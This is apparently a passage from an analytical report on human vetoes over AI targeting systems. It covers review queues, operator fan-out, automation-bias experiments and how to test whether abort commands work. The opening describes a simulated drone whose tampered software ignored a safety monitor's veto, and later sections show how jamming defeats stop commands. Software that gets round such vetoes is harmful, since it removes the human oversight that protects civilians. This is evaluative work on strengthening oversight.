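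The last factor, whether the stop works, depends on which component carries it out. Borghoff and colleagues tampered with the control software of a simulated drone so that it flew towards a building and ignored a safety monitor's veto. The drone hit the building in all ten runs when that software was responsible for obeying the veto, but stopped short every time when a separate gate between the software and the autopilot enforced it. The veto came from an automatic monitor, but a human refusal that passes through compromised software would have the same weakness. A stop that works 98 percent of the time in ordinary tests might therefore never work during a cyberattack.

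### When recommendations have to wait

The calculation so far assumes that the operator has only one recommendation to review. If recommendations arrive faster than people can review them, time spent waiting for review may account for most of the latency.

The simplest model is a queue with a single reviewer. Suppose recommendations arrive at random, on average 10 an hour, and that reviews take 5 minutes on average, with many shorter and a few much longer. The reviewer can handle 12 an hour and is therefore busy 10/12, or 83 percent, of the time. The average wait before a review begins is the busy share divided by the spare capacity:

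0.833 / (12 − 10) = 0.417 hours, or 25 minutes

| Recommendations per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 min |
| 8 | 67% | 10 min |
| 10 | 83% | 25 min |
| 11 | 92% | 55 min |
| 12 | 100% | No steady state; the backlog keeps growing |

At 12 recommendations an hour, some may have to wait even though the reviewer has exactly enough time on average, because they come in bursts and the reviewer can't use the quiet minutes between bursts to review later ones. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) describes the same pattern in a model with several doctors, where the chance of having to wait stays modest until the doctors are about 80 percent busy, then climbs steeply.

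During a wait, a system with a human in the loop holds the attack, and the target may escape, while a system with a human on the loop goes ahead with it. In the example of 10 attacks an hour, if each had a 30-second veto window that opened when it appeared on the reviewer's list, about 82 percent of the windows would close before the reviewer began to look at the attack.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, turns this into a design rule. Human review is too slow if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be undone. The designer must then add reviewers, send them fewer cases, block that type of action, or have the system treat an unanswered request as a refusal. The drone in Trabucco's story instead fired when nobody answered. The rule is good, but it uses the expected wait, and as with a single refusal, some responses can come too late even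 when the average is short enough. A stricter version would require 95 or 99 percent of waits to fall within that limit.

Better scheduling can't make up for a real shortage of reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) proves that if the human work needed to keep errors within a limit exceeds what the staff can do, either the queue grows without bound or errors exceed the limit. The remedies are to hire people or turn work away. An auditor can use this arithmetic to check reported figures. If a headquarters reports one reviewer, 12 recommendations an hour, five minutes of review for each and no backlog, those statements can't all be true for long. One likely explanation is that the reviews are getting shorter, since at four minutes each the average wait falls to 16 minutes.

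An overloaded reviewer might do better by ignoring some cases. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) considers an operator with 10 decisions to make in 30 seconds, where a decision is worth very little until the operator has spent several seconds on it. The best policy is to drop six decisions and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four. Under the paper's formula, this is worth about 3.7 points out of a possible 10, against 1.2 for spending three seconds on every decision. With a human in the loop, dropping a decision means the attack doesn't happen, but with a human on the loop, it means the attack goes ahead unchecked.

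The simple queue assumes that a reviewer works at the same rate after ten hours as after one, and that the time already spent on a case gives no clue to how much longer it will take. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) drops the second assumption and lets review time vary with the operator's mental state. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) surveys a model by Savla and Frazzoli in which review time depends on recent workload. The best policy in that model sometimes holds back new work from an operator who is idle but has recently been too busy. These models are more realistic but still do not come close to describing a targeting officer. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009), which proves a result of this kind, calls its model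 only "loosely inspired" by human performance.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots or vehicles that one person can operate effectively at once. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derives it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT), called interaction effort in the paper, is how long the person needs to get the robot going again.

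Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If a drone can fly unattended for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention (invented figures), one person can supervise six drones, because the 10 minutes that one flies unattended are enough to attend to the other five.

Olsen and Wood found neglect time hard to measure because people often stepped in before a robot got stuck. They replaced it with activity time, the time a robot actually works between commands, and divided that by interaction time. Eight people then competed to search mazes, each with 18 simulated robots. They kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots were simple and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the average for route-planning robots rose to 9.1. The equation held fairly well, except when people could barely keep one robot going. Because the average depended so much on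 the maze, a claim that "one operator can supervise eight drones" means little without a description of the task.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that the formula leaves out waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They added both delays as wait time (WT):

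Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A three-minute wait would cut the invented example from six drones to three.

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences, working at one of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Across all levels, operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with a problem, and a drone in the queue waited an average of 35.0 seconds. Problems that the operator had failed to notice lasted an average of 263.7 seconds. Including these waits reduced the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, by 36 percent at the highest level and by up to 67 percent at the others.

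The study had only three people at each level, and its simulation ran several times faster than real time, so nobody should apply these times to a real mission. Most of the problems concerned routes and schedules, and the study did not measure how often people vetoed a wrong target. The relative lengths of the delays are still informative. Noticing was by far the longest delay, and a latency test that first tells the operator to watch for an alert would leave most of it out. Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The reviewer who receives 10 recommendations an hour is well above 70 percent.

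Later work suggests that the usual formulas still overestimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common models and found that both gave estimates that were too high. It separates how long a robot can actually look after itself from how long its operator believes it can, and finds that actual fan-out falls as the gap between them widens. It may also help to keep operators below their limit, since teams of operators sharing robots seemed to do better with some spare capacity in simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo.

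Even an accurate fan-out figure measures how many vehicles an operator can keep working, not how many attacks the operator can properly check. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier findings that one person can command 8 to 12 robots, and explains that commanding a whole group at once raises that number. A single command could also halt a whole swarm, which would be a valuable veto, but if 12 drones each propose a different target, the operator still has to check all 12.

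### Whether machine-speed war leaves room for a veto

Supporters of greater autonomy argue that future combat may be too fast for human approval, an argument also found in the new American targeting doctrine. ARI, which wants to keep people involved, sets out the case fairly: a side that observes, decides and acts faster than its enemy has a structural advantage, and software can process information faster than any staff can.

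Some defences plainly leave too little time to require human approval. If a ship detects a missile 20 seconds before impact and must fire at least 10 seconds before impact to stop it, the crew has 10 seconds to approve. With the invented latencies used earlier, only about 8 percent of approvals would arrive in time, so requiring approval would usually mean losing the ship. An operator on the loop would be just as unlikely to veto a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft in time.

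The argument is much weaker for a headquarters choosing buildings to bomb, because a high rate of strikes doesn't mean that each decision has to be quick. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks takes the widely reported figure of 1,000 American strikes on Iran in 24 hours and calculates that this leaves about 86 seconds per targeting decision. But 86 seconds is the average interval between strikes, and would be the time for each decision only if one person made them all, one after another. If every target needed a five-minute review, three reviewers on duty around the clock couldn't keep up. Four could, with an average wait of about 7 minutes, and a fifth would cut the wait to just over a minute. We therefore can't tell from the 86-second figure how long anyone spent on a target. Finding out whether real reviewers had five minutes would require evidence from the war itself.

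More demanding safeguards need more people, but their cost can still be estimated. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend in *AI Decision Support Systems* that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. Assuming, for illustration, three stages and five minutes per target at each stage, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would take at least 11 reviewers on duty at all times. A large military could afford that, though finding enough people with the right training may be harder than paying for them.

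The time a review adds also has to be weighed against the time software saves elsewhere. If software cuts the work of finding a target and planning a strike from six hours to ten minutes, a two-minute human check brings the total to twelve minutes, so the force keeps nearly all the time saved. Paul Scharre, whom ARI quotes, similarly says that a person needs only to authorise the target, not steer the weapon in flight, and that for many uses this would add little time. The delay does matter if the target is about to move, and a commander then has to decide how much checking to give up for the chance to strike.

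Communications are a harder problem than speed. If an enemy jams the link to a drone, the transmission stage never ends, however quickly the human responds. ARI calls this the strongest operational case for autonomy, since a drone that must wait for approval is no longer useful once it is cut off. It adds that an unintended attack is also most dangerous in these conditions, because nobody can call the weapon back.

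### Moving the judgement earlier

One reply to both problems is that a person can decide before the fast part begins. A commander can spend an hour setting a weapon's limits on area, time and target type. War on the Rocks describes automated air defences as completing attacks without human intervention, but within narrow limits that people chose in advance.

Cyber defenders already work like this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses software that must act faster than anyone can approve, for example to isolate a computer that is leaking data. It proposes that an accountable person define in advance which actions the software may take at speed, that people review those actions afterwards, and that the actions be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Someone can reconnect a computer after a false alarm, but no one can reverse a missile strike, so the military version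 lacks the strongest protection in the cyber version.

The remaining protection comes from narrow limits, and its strength depends on how much can change after the commander's decision. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter a search area at random, on average once an hour. The chance that at least one enters is 63 percent if the weapon searches for an hour, 15 percent if it searches for ten minutes, and about 3 percent if it searches for two. These are chances of exposure, and a vehicle that enters is in danger only if the weapon mistakes it for a target. A programme could state how much traffic it expects and set the time limit to match, which a tester could then check. But the risk never reaches zero, and the estimate depends on traffic data that may be badly wrong on a day when people are fleeing.

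Limits on target type have a similar weakness. Limiting a weapon to objects flying towards a ship at missile speed leaves little for a person to judge later, but limiting it to military vehicles leaves much more, because a vehicle's type doesn't show whether its crew is trying to surrender.

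## Experiments on people who judge AI advice

The timing calculation assumed that an operator recognises 70 percent of wrong recommendations. Experiments can measure this rate, because researchers choose which recommendations are wrong and can count how many people follow them. Following wrong advice is a sign of automation bias, and rejecting correct advice is a sign of algorithm aversion. The results so far conflict. In one pair of experiments, people usually changed their minds when a machine contradicted them, while in another the machine's labels made no measurable difference.

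### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They tested 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

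Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They first practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds, and parts of the aircraft were harder to see. After their first answer, they saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, except in a control condition with no advice. The screen described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the researchers randomised whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

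People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could leave an operator worse at judging its advice than having none.

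The upper end of that curve is less certain than the size of the survey suggests. The researchers measured AI background with an index that combined a short quiz with self-reported familiarity and experience. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the quiz questions correctly, so the highest index scores came mostly from self-reports.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the military, since fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets rejected right AI advice about as often as the survey group, in 44.4 percent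 of trials compared with 45.1 percent. But they followed wrong advice less often, in 3.9 percent of trials compared with 9.0 percent.

The cadets also changed their answer more often when the screen described the adviser as well tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent). For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good calibration, and in real life it probably would be. In the experiment, however, both advisers were wrong equally often. An assurance that a system has passed its tests can therefore make people more likely to accept its mistakes, even if the system is no more accurate.

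The two groups differed in more than their military education. In practice, the cadets scored 77 percent and the public 52 percent, when guessing would give 50. Many members of the public had apparently not learned the task or weren't trying, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The cadets were also mostly men, all attended one American academy, and took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common. Cadets still made fewer errors after statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but this doesn't establish that their training was the reason.

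### What the cadets' percentages count

The 3.9 percent figure understates how often cadets followed wrong advice when they received it, because the denominator includes trials in which the advice was right. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to find the answer, and AI advice appeared in four of the nine experimental conditions. That should give about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easier trials with AI advice, close to the 516 that the paper uses as its denominator. The 20 cases in which a cadet followed wrong advice are therefore a share of all these trials, although the advice was wrong in only about half of them.

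The paper's statistical model uses only the trials with wrong advice, and its predictions are about twice as high: 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These figures better measure how often a person goes along with a machine's mistake. The relative gap between the groups is about the same as before.

The same correction makes the figures for algorithm aversion implausible. The cadets "rejected" right advice 229 times, but only about 258 of the 516 trials can have contained right advice, so they would have rejected it nearly 90 percent of the time. The most likely explanation is that the count includes everyone who didn't change their answer, even if they had agreed with the advice from the start. If 77 out of 100 cadets identify an aircraft correctly and the algorithm then gives the same answer, those 77 can keep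 their answer without rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from other reasons for keeping an answer. Their conclusion that people discounted right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice is therefore unreliable.

The share of errors that a person catches is a separate figure. If the cadets' first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, a cadet would catch about 69 out of 100 wrong recommendations. Another 23 would match a mistake the cadet had already made, so the cadet would have no reason to object. In the remaining 8 or so, the cadet would start with the right answer and give it up. The same estimate for the public is 34 caught out of 100.

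So a group that followed wrong advice only 8 percent of the time may have caught 69 percent of errors, not 92 percent. The 69 percent figure happens to be close to the 70 percent assumed in the timing calculation, but it is a rough estimate for a simple task with two possible answers.

### Approving strikes

An officer who reviews proposed strikes must weigh much more than the shape of a tail. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a task closer to that job. Its researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military has used for targeting, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*. They then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were to assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts about a target, according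 to the project plan in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which appears to describe the same study.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study that Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer, ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The study found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky calls for caution because it is a single study.

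This experiment provides the strongest evidence against the common claim that soldiers simply approve whatever a machine proposes. It had far more participants than the cadet study, and they were military personnel from a country whose forces have used such systems in war. But the experiment compared two sources of information, and people can trust both too much. Suppose, hypothetically, that officers approve 90 of 100 wrong targets from human analysts and 80 of 100 from AI. They would show an aversion to AI but still approve most of its wrong targets. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives approval rates, so the size of the aversion is unclear.

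Researchers also disagree about what counts as aversion. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* explains that some use the term only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably better. Others use it whenever people disapprove of an algorithm as such, whether or not it is better. The Israeli result fits the broader meaning. To show aversion in the narrower sense, a study would have to show that the AI's targets were at least as accurate as the analysts'.

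The researchers also added features that explained the AI's recommendations. According to the abstract, these explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. Shereshevsky, however, writes that more detailed information "eliminated" the gap between the groups. Both accounts could describe a gap that became too small to detect.

Whether explanations improve a veto depends on whether they help reviewers catch wrong recommendations. Suppose the screen lists three intercepted telephone calls as the reason for classifying a man as a fighter. One reviewer may open the calls and discover that two of them came from the man's brother. Another may be reassured that there are three calls and approve. The explanation has changed how both reviewers treat the AI, but only the first has caught the mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and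 Conti which found that the best protection against automation bias is a design that makes people verify the output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

An army could test its own explanations by attaching them to seeded errors as well as to correct recommendations. A good explanation would raise approval of the correct recommendations and lower approval of the wrong ones. If it raised approval of both, it would make operators more trusting without making them better at their job.

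Surveys of what soldiers think about AI provide weaker evidence. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes an experiment that varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technology to find out which affected service members' willingness to work with it. According to Kahn and colleagues, studies by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in 2024, and by Lushenko alone in 2025, show that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. A defence ministry can use such findings to judge which systems its soldiers are likely to accept or resist, but not to predict whether a particular officer will notice that a target is wrong.

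The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did, but their attitudes to AI may not explain the difference. They were keener on AI than the public was and also more worried about its dangers. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. In the statistical model, however, neither a person's beliefs about AI nor their background in it predicted whether they followed wrong advice. The model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn describe.

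### Advice that people can and cannot check

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy could see the evidence for themselves throughout. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues 500 metres away and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. A stranger appeared in each clip, carrying a weapon in some and a camera or telephone in others. The trainees had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, while others had labels like those of object-recognition software, some right and some wrong.

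The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues conclude that people who can see for themselves may give a machine's output little weight, a possibility that both supporters and critics of military AI tend to overlook.

The experiment was too small to rule out an effect, though. In one of the two most precise sets of results, the estimate for correct labels was exactly zero, with a wide margin of error. The odds of a right decision with correct labels could have been anywhere from a third lower to 50% higher than the average across all the label conditions. An army considering buying such software would regard either as a large effect.

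If the published coefficients are read as those of an ordinary logit model, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, the trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger in the first, clearer series of clips held a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when he held a camera. They therefore shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have greatly improved these decisions but did not detectably do so. In the second series, the trainees were right about 95 percent of the time when the picture was clear, so a label could add little.

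*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to AI advice they cannot check. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been an enemy or a civilian ally. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online. Neither experiment recruited people for military experience.

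When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second, which was online. They almost never reversed it when the robot agreed. Their first answers had been right 72.1 and 65.0 percent of the time, but after the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and 41.3 percent in the second, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

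Participants had unlimited time to think about the returning image, but this didn't protect them because the mark they needed to see was no longer there. A longer decision window is useful only if the operator has something to check during it. An officer who has ten minutes but sees only the line "confirmed fighter" may judge no better than one who has ten seconds.

Some of this deference was reasonable from the participants' point of view. They were unsure of their own answers, nobody told them how they were doing, and those in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves. People who kept their answer had been more confident in it at the start (in the first experiment, about 66 out of 100, against 49 for those who changed it). But the robot had described itself as fallible, and it disagreed half the time. A perfectly accurate robot would have disagreed only when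 the participant was wrong, which is 28 percent of trials for someone who was right 72 percent of the time. Few participants seem to have concluded that something was wrong with the robot.

The robot's appearance made little difference to how much it influenced people. A life-sized physical robot had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. In the online experiment, a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box led people to reverse 65.1 percent of their answers, compared with 67.9 percent for a talking humanoid. This suggests that a military interface with no human features could be almost as persuasive as a humanoid.

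### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | What they could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Visible features of an aircraft, except in some harder rounds | Most overreliance among people with a little AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young adults | Visible features of an aircraft | Followed wrong advice in 8.3% (cadets) and 18.2% (public) of trials that contained it |
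| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Intelligence about a target, with explanations in some cases | Less willing to approve strikes based on AI; explanations narrowed the gap |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian officer trainees | Live view of the person | No detectable effect of labels |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 civilians | Only their own memory | Reversed 58.3% and 67.3% of answers when the robot disagreed |

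Differences in people's opportunity to check the AI's advice probably explain more of the disagreement between these studies than anything else. People deferred to the machine most often when they had only a fading memory to check it against, and least often when they could still see the evidence. Dobos and colleagues suggest that their own result may also be due to their warning to trainees that labels could be wrong. But Holbrook's robot gave a similar warning about itself, and people still followed it. A warning alone therefore doesn't seem to prevent deference, though a warning combined with a clear view of the evidence might.

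Part of the difference comes from how the researchers calculate their percentages. Holbrook's figures cover only cases in which the machine disagreed with the person, while Kahn and colleagues' figures include people who had already made the same mistake as the machine. If the public's first answers in the aircraft test were right about half the time, as they were during practice, then about 35 percent of those who started with the right answer and received wrong advice would have abandoned their answer. For cadets, the share would be about 11 percent. These rough estimates are still well below Holbrook's figures, but the gap is smaller than the one between the published figures.

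People also seem to want more evidence before they approve a killing, even a simulated one, which many critics of military AI didn't expect. The Israeli personnel were most reluctant to rely on AI when many civilians might be harmed. Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse an answer if they had first identified the target as civilian. But the Australian trainees shot many people who were carrying cameras, which is a reason not to rely on this caution. The trainees were protecting colleagues from a possible attack, so holding fire may have felt more dangerous than shooting.

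Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, which may have made some of them look more independent than real operators would be. Holbrook and colleagues cite research on meal planning in which prompting people to think analytically reduced their overreliance on AI, and they suggest a period of deliberation before any advice appears. The aircraft experiment already had a version of this safeguard. Target-recommendation software normally shows its recommendation first, and a reviewer who first sees a building already labelled "headquarters" may never form an independent view. The cadets' results could therefore be too optimistic for such a system, though nobody has measured by how much.

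The machines in these experiments were also often wrong. About half the advice in the aircraft test was wrong, and the robot's advice was random. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving targeting software could therefore reduce the number of wrong recommendations but make reviewers more likely to accept each wrong one.

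### Why resisting wrong advice is not enough

An operator who rejects every recommendation shows no automation bias, so evaluating a veto requires knowing how often the operator refuses both wrong recommendations and right ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to tell the two apart from a general readiness to say no. The measure of ability, called d′, is the distance between the two refusal rates after converting each into standard deviations on a bell curve:

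d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations refused) − z(share of right recommendations refused)

Two operators can be equally good at recognising mistakes even if one is more suspicious than the other. In an invented example, operator A refuses 70 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones, which gives 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.8. Operator B, who is more suspicious, refuses 90 percent of wrong recommendations and 30 percent of right ones, which gives 1.28 + 0.52, also 1.8.

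| Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks stopped | 35 | 45 |
| Wrong attacks approved | 15 | 5 |
| Right recommendations refused | 95 | 285 |
| Override rate | 13% | 33% |

A study that measured only automation bias would rank B far above A. Someone whose main concern is civilian deaths might agree, since B prevents ten more wrong attacks and a refused strike kills nobody directly. That view is reasonable for planned strikes on buildings, but in the defence of a ship, a refused interception could lead to the crew's deaths. Also, only about one in seven of B's refusals is justified, and a headquarters that sees this may start to overrule B or ask for a written reason each time. That pressure would weaken the freedom to refuse, which the veto also depends on.

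Algorithm aversion, or distrust of a machine's advice, can also remove a protection against mistaken attacks. If software correctly identifies an aircraft as civilian or an object as a camera, an operator who disregards it may fire anyway. Anyone who tests a veto should therefore include recommendations not to attack and count how often people override them.

This makes it hard to judge any real safeguard from the existing results. Personnel in the Israeli study were less willing to approve AI-backed strikes, which could mean that they were better at spotting bad targets or that they were more suspicious of all targets. The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is similarly ambiguous, because the published count of rejected right advice doesn't isolate real rejections. Both designs could already provide better data if the researchers reported responses to right and wrong recommendations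 separately and, in the aircraft test, also reported whether each person's first answer agreed with the advice.

### Conditions that the experiments leave out

None of these studies shows how an operator's ability to catch errors changes with the length of the decision window. Horowitz and Kahn expected from earlier research that time limits would increase automation bias, so they did not make this a main question in their study. The cadet study used limits of 7 and 10 seconds but did not report results for each separately. The Australian clips all lasted about 20 seconds, and Holbrook's participants had no time limit. An experiment could fill this gap by giving trained operators the same mixture of right and wrong targets with windows of 10, 30 and 120 seconds. It could show, for example, that performance stops improving after 30 seconds, or that it has barely begun to improve by then.

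The survey also doesn't test the effects of fatigue. The median cadet finished it in 12 minutes, and cadets saw an average of four or five wrong recommendations, more than enough to keep them suspicious. If a targeting officer receives ten recommendations an hour and 1 percent of them are wrong, one mistake arrives every ten hours on average. The officer might work a whole shift without seeing a mistake and then have to notice one at four in the morning. Researchers have a practical reason to make errors common, since at a 1 percent error rate they would need about 5,000 recommendations to observe 50 mistakes. But frequent errors remove the boredom that makes rare errors hard to catch.

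The participants also had no superior officer waiting for an answer. A cadet who disagreed with the algorithm only had to click on a different option. The reward for taking part was bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that the organisation would then cause mistakes even if no individual had automation bias. They suggest studying this in a laboratory with teams in which one person could have the authority to pressure another.

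For systems with a human on the loop, the most serious gap in these experiments is errors of omission, in which a machine fails to raise an alert and a person who has come to depend on alerts does nothing. Kahn and colleagues could measure only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, because participants could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation. The other experiments also presented each case directly to the participant. A supervisor of an autonomous weapon may get no such prompt. If the weapon classifies a bus as a military truck with high confidence, nothing triggers a request for help, and the supervisor has to notice the bus unaided while the attack goes ahead by default.

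## Testing the operator and the system together

Before fielding a weapon, the army can test it under the rare errors, long shifts and impatient commanders that the experiments left out, because it has the weapon and the operators and can choose which recommendations will be wrong. Developmental testing checks a design against its specification, often with engineers at the controls. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use the product in realistic conditions. Operational testing matters more for an operator's veto, because engineers who know what the software gets wrong are poor substitutes for soldiers without that knowledge.

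### Designing the test

Suppose an army wants to field a drone that proposes targets to an operator, who can reject a proposal on the screen or, after approving it, call off the missile until five seconds before impact. The testers connect the real control station, radio and missile computer to a simulator, so they can repeat a situation as often as they like without hurting anyone. They then fire a few inert missiles to check whether the simulated missile behaves like the real one.

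Crews from the units that will use the drone work ten-hour shifts and receive about ten proposals an hour. Most proposals are right, but the testers plant some wrong ones, such as a bus labelled as an army truck. Some of these errors should be subtle. Before the test, a panel with unlimited time agrees on the correct answer to each case, to prevent later disputes about which proposals were wrong. If the drone also has a mode in which it attacks unless someone intervenes, the test needs cases in which no alert draws attention to the misidentified bus.

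The crews shouldn't know how many errors to expect. They will still know they are in a test, which probably makes them more careful than on an ordinary shift. An officer playing the commander can test their freedom to refuse by telephoning every hour on some shifts to ask why so few targets have gone through. If crews stop fewer errors on those shifts than on shifts without calls, the veto is vulnerable to pressure from commanders.

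The testers also need to find out when a stop command no longer works. A program can send the commands, so this part doesn't need a crew. It sends them at different moments before the claimed point of no return, and some just after it, first over a clean link and then over one that the testers jam. The results might look like this:

| Abort sent before impact | Missiles diverted, clean link | Missiles diverted, jammed link |
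|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| 7 s | 50 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| 5.5 s | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| 4 s | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The manufacturer's figure of five seconds is about right for a clean link. Under jamming, even an abort sent ten seconds before impact sometimes fails, so the operator has less time to decide than the specification states. Testers should also compare the missile's path with the message on the operator's screen. If the station shows "aborted" when someone presses the button, before the missile confirms it, the operator has no reason to try again.

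### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what an evaluator needs. Each can mislead if the testers count the wrong thing.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors stopped | Wrong attacks prevented, divided by all wrong attacks planted | Counting a refusal that came too late |
| Right recommendations wrongly refused | Refusals of right recommendations, divided by all right recommendations | Omitting it, so that a crew that refuses everything gets a perfect score |
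| Decision latency at the 95th percentile | The time within which 95 percent of refusals take effect | Reporting it without the number of errors that nobody refused |
| Workload | Recommendations per hour, share of time busy, and the crew's own rating | Measuring only a quiet hour |
| Time from command to actual stop | From the button press to an observed change in the weapon's behaviour | Trusting the confirmation on the screen |

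The latency figure can mislead because it leaves out missed errors, which have no latency. A crew that quickly refuses ten obvious errors but never notices ten subtle ones would have an excellent 95th-percentile latency. Reporting the latency alongside the share of errors stopped keeps readers from mistaking this for good performance.

The testers should report all five for each level of workload. If a crew stops 90 percent of errors at five proposals an hour and 60 percent at fifteen, an average of 75 percent would describe neither situation. A commander could use the separate figures to decide how many proposals an hour to allow.

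### How many seeded errors are enough

If crews miss a share p of wrong recommendations, the chance that they catch all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent, testers need a run of catches so long that crews who miss 5 percent would achieve it less than one time in twenty:

0.95ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

That takes 59 seeded errors with none missed. With 0.99 in place of 0.95, the same formula gives the 299 trials mentioned earlier for a failure rate below 1 percent.

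A test that allows no misses will often fail good crews. Crews who miss only 1 percent of errors would get through all 59 just 55 percent of the time. Allowing a miss or two makes the test fairer but longer:

| Misses allowed | Errors needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Chance that crews who miss 1% pass that test | Errors needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 299 |
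| 1 | 93 | 76% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 628 |

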